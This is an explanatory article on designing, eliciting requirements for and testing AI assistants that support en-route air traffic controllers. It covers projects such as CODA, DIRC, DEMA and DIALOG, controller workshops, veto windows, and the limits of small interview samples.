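# AI assistants for air traffic controllers: specifying them, calibrating trust in them and testing their safety

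## What controllers do and what AI assistants would do for them

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at a safe distance from one another and moving in good order. They are licensed to give instructions to aircraft, and each is responsible, alone or with a partner, for a block of airspace called a sector. Tower and approach controllers handle flights near airports, and en-route controllers handle them in between. Several European research groups now want to give en-route controllers a digital assistant, which is software that advises the controller, or takes over a limited task and reports what it is doing. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) counts more than five decades of research on automating the job, but people still make the decisions in today's control rooms.

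### One flight through a sector

Before an airliner cruising at flight level 340 (roughly 34,000 feet) crosses from one sector into another, the controllers of the two sectors agree on the point and level at which it will cross. They call this coordination. Every flight needs one such agreement to enter a sector and another to leave it. Near the border, the pilot switches to the new sector's radio frequency and calls in, and from then on the new sector's controller gives the instructions.

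In many en-route centres, two controllers share a sector. The radar controller, also known as the executive or tactical controller, watches the radar display and talks to the pilots. The planning controller sits alongside, looks at flights due in the next ten or twenty minutes, agrees entry and exit levels with neighbouring sectors and tries to remove problems before they reach the radar controller. In quiet periods, one person may do both jobs.

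Both of them use flight strips. A strip is a narrow slip of paper, or a line on a screen in newer systems, that shows a flight's call sign, aircraft type, route and level. The controller marks each new instruction on it. At NATS, the main British provider of air navigation services, trainees still learn on paper. Carvell and colleagues describe how trainees use the strips to spot potential conflicts as well as to keep a record. Electronic strips let other software read the information, but the controller has to enter it by hand, which adds work.

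Now suppose a second aircraft is climbing from level 280 to level 360 and will cross the airliner's path. The controller has to keep the two apart by at least one of the separation minima, commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically in en-route radar control. A loss of separation occurs only when the aircraft are closer than both minima. A conflict is a loss of separation that is predicted to happen if nobody acts. Prediction matters because two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they cover 5 miles in 20 seconds.

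The controller's simplest answer is to stop the climbing aircraft at level 330, a thousand feet below the airliner, and let it continue once the two have passed. Turning one aircraft behind the other would also work. NATS teaches its trainees to prefer solutions that stay safe if no further instruction follows. Carvell and colleagues call this habit fail-safe and say it underlies all the controlling technique in the basic course. Stopping the climb at 330 is fail-safe, but clearing the aircraft straight to 360 is not, because it may not get through the airliner's level in time.

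An instruction or permission of this kind is called a clearance, and the controller gives it by voice. *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a research testbed for conflict detection, sets out the standard loop: the pilot makes contact, the controller issues the clearance, the pilot reads it back, and the controller checks the readback and corrects any error before the pilot acts. The check is meant to catch mistakes such as a pilot hearing "three five zero" when the controller said "three three zero". When the airliner nears the far border at its agreed level, the controller gives the pilot the next frequency and the flight leaves the sector.

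None of these steps is hard in isolation, but a busy sector holds many flights, each at a different point in the sequence. Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, point out that controllers must keep pace with a process they cannot pause, while also arranging the traffic so that their own work stays manageable. To do this, controllers maintain what they call "the picture", an up-to-date grasp of where everything is and where it is going, which psychologists call situation awareness.

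### Alerts, advisories and delegated tasks

Controllers already have software that detects possible conflicts. A medium-term conflict probe predicts each flight's path, typically up to about twenty minutes ahead, from its flight plan, radar position, cleared level and the wind. It flags pairs of flights whose predicted paths come too close. Many versions also let the controller test a new route or level before offering it to the pilot. Prediction errors grow with time, so a probe that predicts far ahead will flag some pairs that would have passed safely without the controller intervening.

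Short-term conflict alert extends aircraft's current radar tracks about two minutes forward and warns the controller, on the display and sometimes with a sound, when a loss of separation is close. Engineers class it as a safety net because it matters only when ordinary planning and clearances have already failed.

The last barrier is the airborne collision-avoidance system in the cockpit, best known as TCAS. It works independently of the ground, interrogating the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimating the time to their closest approach. It first alerts the crew to the other aircraft. If the threat persists, it issues a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend, usually well under a minute before the closest approach. If both aircraft are equipped, their systems coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. Pilots must follow the advisory even when it contradicts the controller.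 Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed an instruction to descend from a controller who was covering two workstations alone, while its TCAS called for a climb. The other crew descended as its own TCAS required, and 71 people died in the collision.

An alert reports a problem and leaves the solution to the person who receives it. An advisory proposes a solution, such as a turn or a new level, which the controller may accept or reject. By this definition, a TCAS "advisory" is closer to an order. With a delegated task, the software chooses an action and carries it out, within limits, while the controller supervises or attends to something else. A trial in the European research project JARVIS illustrates the step from alert to advisory. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports that eight experienced en-route controllers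 separated traffic with a conflict detection tool alone, then with the same tool plus AI proposals learned from real controllers' decisions, and also with proposals derived from expert judgement.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 what is now a standard framework in human factors research for making such comparisons. Automation can enter a task at any of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. At each stage the machine may do a little or nearly everything. Radar and electronic strips belong to the first stage. The conflict probe and the short-term alert belong to the second, since they only turn positions into predictions. TCAS reaches the third, and on some aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre, which is the fourth. TCAS is the one widely used tool that chooses an action for separating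 aircraft, and it serves pilots in an emergency. Carvell and colleagues report that the tools controllers use identify conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do. They name ARGOS, a prototype under development at Eurocontrol, the organisation that manages Europe's air traffic network, as the closest any system has come to automating the decision. ARGOS relies on hand-written rules of thumb instead of recent AI methods.

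Moving into the later stages brings known hazards. Researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what the operator does with the automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Victor Riley described two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, for example accepting a proposed climb without looking at the traffic above. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when people stop reacting to an alarm that has been false too often. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) adds two related terms that recur in the literature. Complacency is checking the system too seldom, and so missing a fault or noticing it late. Automation bias is using the system's suggestion as a substitute for looking at the information.

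Even a controller who relies on automation sensibly can experience the out-of-the-loop problem. People who monitor an automated system are slow to notice that they need to step in, and then need more time to work out what state the system is in. A controller who takes back a conflict from software may have to rebuild the mental picture of the traffic that they would already have if they had been clearing aircraft by hand. Meanwhile, the aircraft can be closing at up to 15 miles a minute.

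### Traffic and staffing

Service providers and their research partners accept these hazards because they want more capacity from a limited number of controllers. European traffic reached a new summer high in 2026. *Eurocontrol meldet Rekordsommer mit weniger Verspätungen* (Fink, 2026) reports that Eurocontrol counted an average of 35,959 flights a day from June to August, 2.4 percent more than a year earlier. Shortages of capacity and staff in air traffic control accounted for 49 percent of en-route delay, thunderstorms for 43 percent and strikes for 1 percent. Eurocontrol expects traffic to grow by 2.1 percent a year up to 2032, according to *Wegen Spannungen in Nahost*, an airliners.de article from October 2026. Over six years that compounds to about 13 percent.

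The size of the staff shortage is harder to determine. Travel Weekly's *Data backs predicted rise in summer flight delays* gives Eurocontrol's 2025 estimate that areas with high delays had 10 to 20 percent fewer controllers than they needed. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set a target in May 2026 of 12,563 fully certified controllers. It employs about 11,000 and has 4,000 more in training, CP24's *FAA slashes hiring target saying it can keep the skies safe* (2026) reports. That leaves a gap of roughly 1,500, compared with the shortfall of about 4,000 in the agency's 2024 plan. Much of the difference comes from a new way of calculating the need, and the controllers' union, which had no part in the plan, disputes the method, according to the magazine Flying. The agency's controllers worked 2.2 million hours of overtime in 2024, at a cost of 200 million dollars.

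The pressure does not rise in step with traffic. Delay from traffic restrictions in Europe fell by 17 percent in the same record summer, to 3.3 minutes a flight. Staffing is also a reason both to relieve overloaded controllers and to run a sector with one controller where there are now two. An assistant good enough for the first purpose may be nowhere near good enough for the second.

### Four proposed assistants

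DIALOG helps controllers handle requests from pilots, for instance for another level or a more direct route. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF coordinates the project, which runs from 2024 to 2027. SESAR, the European Union's research programme for air traffic management, funds it. SINTEF's *DIALOG* page lists the French and German service providers among the partners. *Towards Digital Assistance in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes the system's three parts. An Intent Inferring System processes the radio exchange and identifies the request. A Teammate Awareness Service estimates the controller's workload from physiological data. A Teamwork Assistant then selects the kind of help to give and presents the information in a form that suits the controller's current state.

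Speech recognition turns a radio call into words, and further software then has to turn the words into meaning. For example, from a spoken instruction that includes "descend flight level eight zero", software from the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2023) extracts a call sign, a command type (descend) and a value (80). DIALOG does something comparable with what the pilot says. Its developers built an ontology of pilot requests, a structured catalogue of the kinds of request and how they relate, and task models of how a controller responds to each. Operational experts checked the task models. The first prototype recognises requests and predicts the controller's next actions, according to the European Commission's summary of the project's first year (CORDIS, *Deciphering Intents of Air traffic controllers, workLOad assessment and Gaze analysis*). For a request to climb, useful information would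 probably include the traffic at the higher level and whether the next sector will accept the flight there.

DIALOG is at an early stage, aiming for level 2 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operation. Its workload estimates have looked promising in "subject-dependent" tests, in which the model has already learned from data on the same person, but estimating workload is harder for a controller whose data it has not learned from. Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, the share of words the software gets wrong. One wrong digit in a flight level barely changes this rate, and *AIRHILT* notes that the rate does not show how a recognition error would affect a pilot or controller in a critical event.

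DEMA, the Digital Enroute Air Traffic Management Assistant, comes from Linköping University and the Swedish air navigation service provider LFV. Lundberg and colleagues have tried it in three roles with controllers: coordinating a route with a neighbouring sector, steering one flight clear of three others, and watching for when a flight can take a shorter route that avoids restricted areas. In the third role, DEMA only operates tools that Swedish controllers already have, and the controller still checks the route for conflicts.

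CODA, the Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant, adjusts how much of the controller's work it takes on. In *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025) describe how it estimates the controller's workload, stress, vigilance and fatigue from traffic measures and bodily signals such as brain activity, skin conductance and pulse. Decision rules then select no automation, partial delegation or full delegation of tasks, with the software handling non-critical aircraft.

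DLR's DIRC, the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller, goes furthest. (DLR has also spelled out the R as "Radar".) *Empowering Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control through Smart Interaction Design* (Tyburzy, Jameel and colleagues, 2024) explains that DIRC detects and resolves conflicts and coordinates handovers, and that DLR designed it for sectors with a single human controller. An extra screen lists the aircraft under DIRC's control and the commands it has issued. The controller can also use this screen to take back an aircraft or answer DIRC's requests for approval. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* states that controllers with DIRC handled up to 125 percent of a sector's declared capacity in simulation.

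On the four-stage scale, DIALOG's current prototype mostly gathers and analyses information, though the project also foresees assistants that complete a task on their own. DIRC covers all four stages. CODA moves along the scale depending on the state of the controller and the traffic, while DEMA moves depending on the role the controller gives it.

### Tool or teammate

Developers often describe such systems as human-AI teaming, a term with no agreed definition. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues require at least three features: the human and the AI work towards a common goal, each depends on what the other does, and they change how they share the work as it proceeds. To work this way, each needs to make its intentions and reasons known to the other. A conflict probe does not meet these criteria, because it produces the same output whatever the controller is doing.

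Whether the newer assistants pass is disputed. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues ran a workshop with twenty people developing assistants in JARVIS for cockpits, control rooms and airports. The participants regarded their current products as "a clever tool delivering information", several steps short of a team member, and one asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?" The challenge they raised most often was interface design, with 15 mentions, compared with 4 for anything to do with teams. The workshop was a small exercise that took up 25 minutes of a management meeting at a single project. The participants included managers and communication staff as well as engineers, and the groups competed for a badge by listing as many challenges as they could.

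Causse and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that conventional automation carries out fixed functions, whereas a digital assistant works as a teammate because it tries to anticipate the operator's needs and adapt to the operator's state. Their review covers several systems they helped build, including CODA, and they acknowledge that developers often test such assistants on very few people, in two cases only three pilots. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Causse and colleagues are describing what designers intend, while the JARVIS developers were describing what they had working at the time.

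The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds to the confusion by using "human-AI teaming" for the middle of its three levels of AI, where delegating a task to the software is enough to qualify. DIRC and CODA fit the stricter definition best, because the division of work between person and software shifts during operation. Even there the partnership is unequal, because human operators are responsible for safety. Whatever the arrangement is called, a controller responsible for an aircraft that DIRC is steering needs to know what DIRC will do with it next.

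## Finding out what controllers need: interviews and workshops

Before building an assistant, developers have to learn which parts of the job controllers would hand over, on what conditions, and what they would need to see while the software worked. In most projects, developers ask controllers about this in interviews and group workshops, then turn the answers into requirements. A requirement states what the system must do in a form that someone can later check. "Controllers want to stay in charge" is too vague to check, so developers might replace it with "The controller can cancel an automated action for ten seconds after the notification."

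Many teams follow ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design. They work out who will use the system and in what setting, specify requirements, produce a design, have users evaluate it against the requirements, and return to any step that needs more work. The teams below differ in whom they consulted and in how much of the design they had already fixed by then.

### A procedure for asking

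The team first has to choose whom to ask. Radar controllers, planning controllers and supervisors do different jobs, and a feature that helps one may be useless to another. Controllers who worked a sector last week remember details that a retired colleague has forgotten, but short-staffed service providers are slow to release active controllers, which may be why instructors and former controllers so often take part in this research. The team should record each participant's role, unit and years of experience so that later readers can tell whose requirements they are reading.

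The session starts with current work. Before showing the controllers any AI, the facilitator asks what takes up their time, what interrupts them and which coordination is a burden, because people who have just seen a demonstration tend to comment on the demonstration. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, give this reason for opening the first workshop of the CODA project with routine activities and pain points.

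They then asked not only what help controllers wanted, but also which tasks should stay with the controller, when help would be unsafe or disruptive, and what information controllers would need before they accepted any delegation. Engineers who have only a list of wishes know what to build but little about when it should stay switched off. For instance, a controller might gladly let software prepare standard arrival routes, but not while the order of the arrivals is still changing.

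Later sessions show prototypes, from paper sketches to clickable mock-ups to working software. People criticise a sketch freely because it took little effort to make, but timing is hard to judge from a drawing. In CODA the researchers used only neutral prompts, asking for examples, reasons and boundary cases, and did not propose solutions. For DEMA, the Swedish assistant, controllers tried two delegation scenarios individually in a simulator and noted their own reflections before a group discussion later that day. This makes it harder for one confident speaker to set everybody's opinion.

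Afterwards the researchers split their notes into single points, group these into themes and write at least one requirement for each theme. They should keep a dated record that links each requirement to the comments behind it and shows what became of every comment, including those the team rejected. When only two people take part, the number of times a point came up is a poor guide to its priority. Veyrié and colleagues gave priority to comments that recurred, concerned safety or authority, revealed a risk of confusion, or were feasible to act on. A single remark was enough if it exposed a safety-critical ambiguity, such as doubt about who was responsible for a task.

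### Task analysis, observation and incident interviews

Controllers asked how a flight enters their sector usually give a tidy summary. Hierarchical task analysis supplies the missing detail. The analyst writes down a goal, divides it into smaller goals, and adds a plan that sets out their order and conditions. To accept a flight from a neighbouring sector, the planning controller reads the proposed level and crossing point, checks them against other traffic, agrees or proposes something else, and records the result. Under the plan, a planner who finds a conflict must make a counter-proposal before agreeing to anything. Each of these steps is a candidate for software, and the analysis helps designers see what else a step accomplishes. For example, if software agreed the level by itself, the planner would lose the moment at which they normally learn about the flight.

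CODA's researchers used a catalogue of routine en-route events, such as a change of transponder code or a handover, and asked controllers in one workshop to sort the project's tasks into critical, not critical and unsure. Some tasks did not always belong in the same category. Holding, in which aircraft circle while they wait, could be critical or not depending on how many aircraft were involved. The team concluded that an assistant has to consider the situation as well as the type of task.

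Observation reveals things that controllers do but don't think to mention. A researcher sits beside a working controller, or watches a recording, and logs actions, interruptions and pauses. Veyrié and colleagues point out that a controller may delay an instruction on purpose, to keep sequencing options open, to wait for a pilot's readback or because the frequency is congested. An assistant could easily treat the delayed instruction as an overdue task and offer to do it. An observer who notices the pause can ask about it after the shift.

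Interviews about one past incident can produce details that are hard to get from general questions. John Flanagan, an American psychologist who had studied aircrew in the Second World War, described the critical incident technique in 1954. In the late 1980s, Gary Klein and colleagues developed a more detailed version, the critical decision method. The participant recounts a difficult case, and the interviewer builds a timeline from it. They then go back over each decision to establish what the participant noticed and expected and which options they considered, and finish with "what if" questions. For an assistant, the interviewer might ask at which minute the controller would have liked to hand something over to it, and at which minute a notification would have done harm.

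### CODA's starting point

CODA's first design rules came largely from existing literature. *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, by Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, describes how project members gathered this literature without a systematic search. They found little on systems like theirs, so they included work from other fields, such as the car industry. They brainstormed and wrote a draft before showing it to three former controllers, all men, at the premises of a European service provider. The former controllers could correct the draft but had no say in the questions it covered.

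They made four main points. No two traffic situations are alike, so CODA must not interfere with the plan a controller has in mind. Some stress helps controllers work well, so stress alone is not a reason for CODA to step in. Too many notifications would disturb the controller's mental model of the traffic. Finally, the project should rethink the word "critical", which suggested to them that something abnormal was happening. They proposed using it for any task that needs action within a limited time, and thought CODA could make such tasks much easier.

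The published result is a list of fourteen adaptation strategies, which govern how work passes between person and machine, and fifteen guidelines for the interface. The point about stress appears in a strategy that requires CODA to distinguish effective from ineffective stress. Another strategy reserves critical tasks for the controller in all cases. Under the definition the three men proposed, that rule would keep CODA away from work where they expected it to help. Marsman and colleagues left operational experts to decide when a task becomes critical.

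The developers also assumed, "for the time being", that the controller could neither override CODA nor customise it. This was hard to reconcile with the rest of the list, in which the controller's input always leads in managing conflicts and users can undo accidental entries. The assumption was a working simplification and did not last beyond the workshops.

The project's records differ on how those workshops began. SESAR 3 JU's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024), an official CODA document, says that the team "first assessed the capabilities of digital assistants" and their possible benefits to air traffic control. The team then brainstormed scenarios meant to strain criteria such as safety, fuel use and workload, while accepting that this was not the best way to get realistic ones. According to the OSED, four controllers took part in one workshop and six in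 another. The 2026 account by Veyrié and colleagues starts from pain points and includes no workshop with six controllers. The six-controller workshop cannot be the one they date to July 2024, because the final edition of the OSED appeared that May.

Both descriptions may be true of different parts of the work. Even in the later account, participants at the first workshop received the project's assumptions, a task list and early paper sketches. This matters when judging the requirements, because a group that starts with what software could do will tend to find uses for it.

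The early scenarios describe a more ambitious assistant than the one CODA ended up with. In one, the AI may propose descending an aircraft to resolve a conflict. When the controller runs out of time, the AI sends data-link messages telling six arriving flights to follow their filed routes and keep their levels, and an asterisk appears on each flight's label. In another, sensors give controllers running feedback on their own mental state. CODA later left conflict detection and resolution entirely to the controller. The controllers who reviewed the final prototype did not want running feedback, but they did ask for something like the asterisk.

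In December 2023 the project also presented its concept to an advisory board, whose eight external members came from regulators, controllers' associations, other research projects and the specialist press. Most found the concept feasible and expected benefits, but general approval of a presentation gives designers very little guidance.

### Three workshops in Toulouse

The workshops that shaped the interface took place at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. On 22 November 2023, four expert en-route controllers and three student controllers spent three hours identifying tasks an assistant might support and sketching first ideas. On 24 July 2024, two experts and two engineering students specialising in data visualisation reviewed mock-ups and early screens for two hours. In early October 2024, two experts spent two hours on the final prototype.

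All the experts were ENAC instructors with more than fifteen years' experience. The project involved eight of them in total, so nobody came twice. The experts who saw each prototype were therefore new to the project, but none returned to check whether the team had understood their earlier comments.

The prototype showed flights and tasks as cards on a board, sorted into columns by who was handling them, beside a timeline of upcoming work. CODA could leave everything to the controller, suggest taking over a routine task and wait for approval, or start taking it over and give the controller a few seconds to veto. Veyrié and colleagues grouped the comments from all three workshops into seven themes.

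| Theme | What controllers told the team | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating routine tasks | Help with routine work is welcome, but "you cannot see what CODA is doing" | Explain each task code on demand; state briefly what CODA will change and when |
| Showing pending work | Unassigned tasks belong between the controller's and CODA's columns, not in a column of their own | Show pending tasks in between; mark which tasks CODA may never take |
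| Time to veto | Five seconds is much too short | A longer or adjustable window; a right to reclaim the task until CODA starts it |
| Predictable mode changes | The display should cover five to six minutes; three becomes uncomfortable | Preview changes on the timeline; prevent rapid switching |
| Mental-state information | A plain "FATIGUE" warning is enough, with details on request | Alert only past a threshold; keep the details off the main display |
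| Fit with the control room | Use the radar screen, mark values CODA has changed, alert the supervisor to overload | Radar integration, a CODA symbol and a channel to the supervisor |
| Trust, training and skills | Controllers need training, have no time for constant checking and want to keep their skills | Gradual introduction; trials in heavy traffic; enough work left for the controller |

The request for five or six minutes' notice reflects how controllers plan. A change in who does what affects their strategy for traffic about five minutes ahead, so a change with less notice can upset a plan they have already made. For training, they recommended demonstrating the system's benefit in sequences of five to ten minutes with significant traffic, since a quiet sector gives little evidence of how useful an assistant is.

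Much of this was already in the rules drawn from the literature. Marsman and colleagues had asked for a visible mode, a forecast of the next mode, restrained updates on the controller's state, and feedback on the radar screen and flight strips. The controllers added specifics that reading would not have supplied: ten or fifteen seconds, five or six minutes, and one word for fatigue.

Reading the literature can even suggest the opposite of what controllers prefer. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) screened 236 articles, reviewed 48 in detail and concluded that people trust humanlike ways of interacting, including speech and natural language, as well as charts and animations. The controllers in Toulouse, who had traffic to watch, preferred a single word. The review allows for this difference,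 because it also found that users' needs depend on the context and on how much attention they can spare. Theis and colleagues offered the review as a basis for studies with real users.

All the quotations that support the seven themes date from October 2024, so they come from two people. Five of the seven topics on that day's agenda reappear among the themes. The earlier workshops raised most of the same concerns in more general terms, but the themes are so tidy partly because of the questions participants were asked.

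CODA also used short online questionnaires, in which respondents judged whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same under different combinations of traffic, task load and mental state. The 215 judgements came from project partners and students as well as expert controllers, and the team used them only as an early guide for tuning the system.

### From a five-second veto to a right to reclaim

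The veto window shows how controllers' comments became a requirement. In November 2023 the controllers wanted to see clearly where their authority ended and CODA's began. The mock-ups that followed let them approve or reject a proposed delegation. Participants in the July 2024 workshop stressed that controllers needed an explicit way to cancel when CODA took the initiative, and the prototype gave them a five-second window in which to do so.

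In October 2024 the reviewers called this "much too short" and told the team that ten seconds would be better and fifteen "even better". As another safeguard, they suggested letting the controller take back any task that CODA has not yet started.

Veyrié and colleagues drew two requirements from these remarks. The veto window should be longer, configurable or both. The controller should also be able to reclaim a task until a defined "commit point", when execution starts. If the controller reclaims a task in time, its card returns to their column, CODA cancels the pending action, and the log records what happened. After the commit point, the controller can still take the task back but has to correct any consequences through normal procedures.

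Five seconds is likely to be too short for some exchanges with pilots, so the veto window might open and close while the controller is still listening to a readback. A longer window helps, but it also delays assistance in the busy period for which the designers intended it. The right to reclaim a task does not depend on a countdown, so if CODA takes charge of a task due in three minutes, the controller has three minutes to change their mind. The veto window is the only protection when CODA begins a task at once.

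Nobody measured whether fifteen seconds is enough for busy controllers to notice a notification, understand it and decide. A configurable window can be adjusted once researchers have timed how long this takes.

Over about a year, CODA changed from a system that controllers could not override to one in which they can approve, reject, veto and reclaim tasks or return to manual mode. Veyrié and colleagues now describe it as a hybrid because the software may start a change in the division of work but the controller can reverse it.

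Other changes are harder to trace. According to the project's chronology, the separate column for unassigned tasks was removed or refined between the July and October workshops, but the quoted complaints about it date from October. Somebody may well have raised the point earlier, and a log that dated every comment and change would show whether they did.

### LOKI: several rounds with two service providers

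DLR developed DIRC in its LOKI project, which ran from April 2022 to March 2026. Bruder, Schulze Kissing and colleagues (2024), in *LOKI*, set out its steps under the ISO standard. Human factors experts met in 2022 to describe the context in which controllers would use the system. Controllers specified requirements in a workshop the same year, and further workshops in 2023 and 2024 compared the design with those requirements. The plan also included an online survey of controllers, dated 2023 in one place but listed in another among the steps still to come in autumn 2024. DLR's *LOKI* page also lists analyses of tasks and interfaces among the methods.

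Bruder, Theis and colleagues (2024), in *User Participation in the Design of Trustworthy Human-AI-Collaboration in Air-Traffic Control*, report that ten experienced controllers from the German and Austrian service providers, DFS and Austro Control, took part in two of the project's early workshops. Using the metaplan method, they wrote ideas on cards, pinned them to a board and sorted them together, so that quieter members could contribute as much as talkative ones. The controllers assessed which of their tasks an AI system could take over and how delegation should work, and the project used their answers in the concept for the prototypes.

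LOKI thus drew on two service providers, whereas CODA's workshops relied on instructors from one school. But LOKI's central question, which tasks could go to an AI system, was narrower than CODA's. Asking this presupposes that some tasks should, so a controller whose worst problem is a clumsy telephone procedure may never mention it.

In a later workshop, active controllers from both providers used working software. Tyburzy, Renkhoff and colleagues (2025), in *User Centered Interface Design for Human Autonomy Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, found that participants rated the interface as more supportive and easier to use than in earlier rounds. In LOKI's workshops, controllers, designers and developers chose solutions together, whereas CODA's researchers only asked questions. Joint design quickly shows everyone what is feasible, but it makes the later ratings harder to interpret, because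 people may give higher ratings to a design they helped to choose.

DLR's account of the project's results, *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), concludes that trust depends on more than performance. Users also need clear information about what the AI can and cannot do, suitable training, and new functions introduced a few at a time. CODA's instructors in Toulouse asked for much the same. Because the two projects were separate and involved different controllers, their agreement supports these points better than either project would alone.

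### SafeTeam: starting from a product

SafeTeam, another EU-funded project, produced a guide for developers with little or no background in human factors. According to CORDIS's *Safe Transition to Digital Assistants for Aviation*, developers should first study the existing system through hierarchical task analysis and interviews, then apply design principles for cooperation between people and automation, and finally work through a set of questions to find risks in the proposed design.

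Its own en-route example began with a product, Victor5, made by the project partner DataBeacon. Victor5 shows live traffic on a display that resembles a controller's screen. It links pairs of aircraft predicted to pass within 9 nautical miles of each other and marks in green the flights that should cross a sector without interfering with other traffic. SafeTeam's *Human factors design principles for an en-route digital assistant* (2023) describes a trial in January and February 2023 in which ten controllers and three supervisors had access to Victor5 for 21 days. DataBeacon recruited them by email with the help of the international controllers' federation, IFATCA. They used the system on their own devices wherever they liked, with a short manual and an invitation to "play" with it, and then filled in a questionnaire.

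The thirteen participants gave Victor5 a score of 75 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on which SafeTeam treats 68 as the minimum. Eight liked the automatic conflict detection best. All thirteen agreed that digital assistants were a technical improvement for controllers, although people who volunteer to try one may already be inclined to think so. One did not trust the system. The participants' main complaints were that they could not centre the screen on their own sector, pick out the flights under their control or enter their own instructions. Some also wanted Victor5 to use flight plans.

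Several of these complaints concern a tool for the radar controller, a role the developers had not intended for Victor5, so they set many of the comments aside as not applicable for now. If they had first asked about current work, they would have known earlier that participants would compare the tool with the console they use every day.

In response to these answers, SafeTeam decided to strengthen conflict detection, the most popular feature, with flight plans and wind data. It also planned to use the numbers of conflicting and non-conflicting flights to measure how complex a sector's traffic is. Participants thought the assistant could be very useful to planning and radar controllers, but SafeTeam chose to design it for the supervisor, who decides which sectors to open and who works in them. A tool for the radar controller would have affected safety-critical procedures and taken much longer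 to approve.

The team then broke down the supervisor's job, which varies so much between centres that no document lists all the tasks. The supervisor receives a plan of sectors and staff, finds cover when someone falls ill, and prepares the roster. As live traffic information arrives, the supervisor merges quiet sectors or splits busy ones, and restricts traffic if there are too few controllers. The breakdown shows where a forecast of complexity would be useful. Existing tools judge a sector's workload mostly by how many flights enter it, which is a poor guide to how many of them will interfere with each other.

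That gave SafeTeam a well-defined task to support, but only three of the thirteen people who had tried Victor5 were supervisors.

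## What interviews leave out and how to check for it

Three supervisors can show that a problem exists, but they are too few to rule out others. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026) points out that an interview can seem successful while important requirements stay hidden. It describes software that tracks the interviewer's script during the conversation. Interviews that used the software covered more of the prepared questions but fewer topics, and they produced a larger share of detailed requirements. Such software is little help with questions that nobody thought to put in the script.

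### Small and similar samples

Suppose a share p of all controllers would raise a particular hazard if a researcher interviewed them. A controller picked at random fails to raise it with probability 1 − p. If n controllers picked this way answer independently, the probability that none of them raises it is (1 − p)^n.

| Interviewees | All miss a hazard that 10% would raise | All miss a hazard that 30% would raise |
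|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 49% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% |
| 8 | 43% | 6% |
| 13 | 25% | 1% |
| 29 | 5% | under 0.1% |

Three former controllers commented on CODA's first design rules, and eight expert controllers came to its workshops, but only two of the eight saw the final prototype. If a hazard was noticeable only in that prototype, and one controller in ten would have spotted it, the chance that both missed it was 81 percent.

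The share of controllers who would raise a hazard in an interview, p, is also smaller than the share who have met it, because an interviewee has to remember the hazard, see that it matters to the assistant, and get an opening to mention it. If none of eight interviewees mentions a hazard, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on p is still 31 percent.

All these figures assume independent answers, but colleagues' answers aren't independent. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a hazard exists at one control centre in ten and everyone who works there would mention it. With eight controllers from eight different centres, the chance that none mentions it is 43 percent, as before. With eight from a single centre, the chance is 90 percent, because either all of them would mention it or none would. For real colleagues, the chance falls somewhere between the two.

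Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, give a reason to expect the overlap. They observed work in two British operations rooms and held discussions of about an hour with twelve controllers. Controllers there belong to a "watch", a group on the same shift pattern, and pick up tips and shortcuts from one another. One controller said that "different watches use things in different ways". Several interviewees from one watch may therefore describe a local habit as if it were standard practice.

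Researchers often stop interviewing when new participants add nothing new. In a uniform group, that may only mean the group has run out of things to say. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that their instructors may be unrepresentative of European controllers and more open to automation, and they recommend repeating the exercise with a larger and more varied group. A team that can hold only eight interviews would do better to spread them across eight centres than to hold them all at one.

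### Imagining a system that does not exist

Carvell and colleagues note that no system now in operation makes controllers' decisions for them. A controller who answers questions about one therefore has to imagine it, which researchers call the envisioned-world problem. *Addressing the envisioned world problem* (Miller and Feigh, 2019) summarises four difficulties that David Woods and Sidney Dekker identified. There are several possible versions of the future workplace. Each description of it leaves out much of the work. Ideas about it easily lose touch with the evidence on how technology changes jobs. And its advocates are too confident that the effects they predict will occur and that no others will. Two controllers who both approve of "an assistant for handovers" may be imagining different assistants.

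Mistakes of this kind can be expensive. Miller and Feigh cite a 14-year, 5-billion-dollar programme to automate air traffic control that never went into service. They blame its narrow focus on technology and the lack of a clear picture of the future work. In Bucharest, designers gave controllers an electronic replica of their paper strips that automatically sorted the strips by time or level. The controllers closed the replica and found other ways to work.

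Dekker and Woods had already tried a remedy in the 1990s, which they called the future incident. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999), they used it to study free flight, a proposal under which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. They wrote pages from imaginary future handbooks and drew static pictures of a future radar display. Four controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher learned the new rules and then had to deal with an emergency together, in which an aircraft's radio and altitude reporting failed just after it reported starting a climb, with two streams of traffic crossing nearby.

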